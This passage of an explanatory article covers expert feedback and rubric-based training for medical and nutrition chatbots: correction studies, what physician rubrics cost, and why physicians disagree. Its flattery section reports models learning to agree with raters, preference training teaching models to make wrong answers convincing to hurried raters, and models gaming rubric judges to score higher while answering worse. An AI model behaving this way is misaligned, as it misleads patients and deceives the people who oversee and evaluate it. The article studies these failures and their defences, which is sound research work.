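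The models in the table are small, with 4 and 7 billion weights, and far weaker than those of late 2026. Two larger models, of 27 and 70 billion weights, showed the same pattern. The feedback came from GPT-5-mini, not a human. GPT-5-mini had the correct answers, and it pointed to the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer. A dietitian correcting a plan has no answer key, so the 69% measures how well a model can use reliable corrections, not how accurate it would become with an ordinary expert's help. The scores are also cumulative, which seems to mean that a question counted as solved if the model answered it correctly in any round. That would hide cases where the model later changed a right answer to a wrong one.

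The automated editor, by contrast, lowered the results. In one check, on mathematics with Gemma, it edited the draft properly only 41% of the time, so careful human editors might do better.

Choi and colleagues used logic puzzles, in which software could check every cell of a grid, to find out which failures were most common. With ordinary comments, the models kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one round to the next. But as the conversation grew, they became worse at fixing the mistakes named in the feedback, and eventually fixed fewer than 10% of the others. When the researchers removed older messages, two of the three models became better at finding unnamed mistakes in later rounds, but the models also lost more of their correct cells. This suggests that after several failed corrections, it may help users to paste the corrected draft into a new chat and then reread all of it.

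A separate study used 15 human experts, each of whom had written at least one research paper in English and chose papers they knew well. Gemma 3 27B summarised part of a paper, and the participant improved the summary with ordinary comments, direct edits or a free mix of both. Participants rated direct edits above comments on all five questions, including satisfaction with the final text and how well the model had accepted corrections, and the largest difference was in fatigue. The model rewrote the whole summary after each comment, so participants had to reread it, and some complained that the model undid edits they had already accepted.

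Participants rated the mix of comments and direct edits highest. Many used comments to restructure the summary and direct edits to polish it. Users can also comment without knowing the right wording. The study recorded participants' opinions after sessions of up to 90 minutes but did not check whether the final summaries were more accurate. A satisfied expert could still have left "lowers cholesterol" where the paper reported only that oats "lowered" it.

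Direct editing has two practical drawbacks. Most commercial providers do not let software continue a model's answer from edited text, and editing leaves the model little chance to flag an expert's mistake. If a dietitian types the wrong protein limit into the draft, the model will probably base the rest of the plan on it. If the dietitian made the same mistake in a comment, the model might flag it. Choi and colleagues didn't test the effect of wrong corrections.

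### The cost of experts

HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026). Lyu and colleagues spent less by having GPT-5.1 write the first drafts. Their 111 physicians worked 632 hours at $24 an hour, which came to $15,173. That is about $2.16 and five and a half minutes per question, for three choices between answers and at least two reviews of a rubric. In five minutes, a physician may notice that an answer does not mention a doctor, but cannot read a cohort study and decide whether the researchers measured smoking properly. Rubrics for critical appraisal would therefore cost far more.

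Reusing the experts' work lowers the cost. Lyu and colleagues condensed the physicians' rubrics into 119 general principles, such as what an answer must do when a question can't be resolved without an examination. Software selected the principles that suited each question and turned them into a rubric. Training on the original questions with these rubrics produced about the same HealthBench score as training with the physicians' own (51.1 against 51.0). Adding 16,872 further questions raised the score to 52.9. *Health-SCORE* proposes a similar list of reusable criteria, including whether an answer contains potentially harmful advice.

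Criteria can be reused too widely. When Gunjal and colleagues applied one fixed list of general criteria to every question, the model did worse than with rubrics written for each question. A judge can't learn from a general criterion such as "contains correct information" that seaweed is an unreliable source of vitamin B12.

*DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model to write long research answers and had a language model write new criteria as training proceeded, using documents it had found. This removes most of the cost of experts, but it also leaves them little involvement in the training.

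Nearly all the expense of grading with a rubric is in deciding what a good answer should contain. Applying the finished rubric costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria, in which the automatic judge cost about $12.

### When the experts disagree

Lyu and colleagues had three physicians compare each pair of answers, and all three agreed only 55% of the time. This implies that any two of them agreed on about 70% of the questions. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choice, so on the 45% of questions where the physicians were split, it learned from a choice that one of the three had rejected.

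In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the causes of such splits in 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, most of which only two physicians had judged. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in strictness were not the main cause. The criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the particular case or on chance, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criterion accounted for much of it.

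The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous. If they would otherwise split on 20% of cases, that would raise the figure to about 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Test designers can therefore prevent some disagreement by adding facts such as a patient's kidney function, though missing information explained only about 3% of the overall variation.

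Physicians' disagreement was lowest, at 19%, on criteria about expressing uncertainty, possibly because they can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they would treat the patient differently. This result is surprising, and it may not hold in nutrition, where experts disagree about the evidence itself. Still, criteria of this kind could work for red meat. Johnston's panel split 11 to three on what to advise, and training a model on the majority's choice would teach it to give one side's advice. A criterion such as "gives the absolute difference in risk and says that experts disagree about its importance" might satisfy all 14 members.

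An agreed criterion can still be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a newer set, with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 that concerned clinical matters, guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. For another 67, the guideline consulted didn't cover the point. A language model did most of the checking, and guidelines can be out of date, so some of the 28 may be correct. But a model trained on these criteria will learn from the wrong ones as readily as from the correct ones.

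### Flattery and persuasive mistakes

Preference training rewards whatever raters choose, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. If dietitians who distrust seed oils pick answers that criticise seed oils, the reward model will learn to favour those answers, and the language model may learn to tell users what they already believe. None of the rubric experiments measured this kind of flattery.

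Relying on specialists should help, because they know more about the subject and are not judging answers to their own questions. In Lyu and colleagues' study, physicians agreed with the original chatbot users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time, less often than they agreed with one another. But specialists also have preferences, and a rubric guards against these better if the people writing it set the criteria before they see any answers. In *ClinAlign*, GPT-5.1 drafted each rubric after receiving both answers and the physicians' choice, so the physicians' preferences could have influenced the criteria.

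A model can also learn to make wrong answers convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that ordinary preference training made models better at persuading people with limited time that an answer was right, but no better at the tasks. Those models are now old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age, because a rater who misses an error rewards it.

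Recent work has found versions of the problem in rubric training, where the judge is usually another model. *MetaRubric* (October 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases where a judge awards the points for a criterion although the answer lacks the required information. The judge may also keep awarding the points after researchers delete that information from an answer. In the oats example, the judge might give three points for absolute risk to an answer that mentions only "a meaningful reduction in risk". Correcting one such award can be enough to make training discourage an answer it would otherwise have encouraged. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) covers the wider pattern, in which a model earns more rubric points while its answers get worse.

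Vague criteria make this easier. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "does not overstate certainty", which still leaves a judge to decide what counts. That is particularly difficult with overgeneralisation, where the fault may lie in one verb. "States the result in the past tense and names the age group" is much easier to check, though a model could satisfy it and still exaggerate in the next sentence.

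One defence, used in *MetaRubric*, is to make the judge's scores depend on evidence in the answer and to revise the criteria as the model's errors change. *DR Tulu* also replaces criteria during training, because a model can learn to exploit a fixed list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used one model to give rewards and another to test the results, which Gunjal and colleagues did not do. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for answer length, so that a model gains less by writing more. For claims about research, the most direct defence is to give the rater the paper and enough time to read it, but that brings back the problem of cost.

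### Keeping a correction

A clinic can preserve a correction after the chat ends by writing it down as a general instruction and adding it to the model's input for similar patients. For GPT-6 Luna's mistake, the instruction might be to check the minimum energy intake for kidney disease before setting a weight-loss target.

Lyu and colleagues tested something similar with their 119 principles. Software found the principles that matched a question, turned them into a rubric and had the model revise its answer against it. Every model they tried scored higher on the hard HealthBench questions without any training. Most of the improvement came in the first few revisions.

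A developer can also collect corrections for training. When a dietitian changes 1,500 kcal to 1,700, the draft and the edited version form a pair for preference training, which takes no extra expert time. The pair is only as reliable as the dietitian's judgement, which nobody checks in a chat. In *ClinAlign*, about a quarter of the rubrics needed at least one more round of revision before both physicians accepted them. A clinic or developer would need a similar second check before letting one dietitian's correction affect the advice other patients receive.
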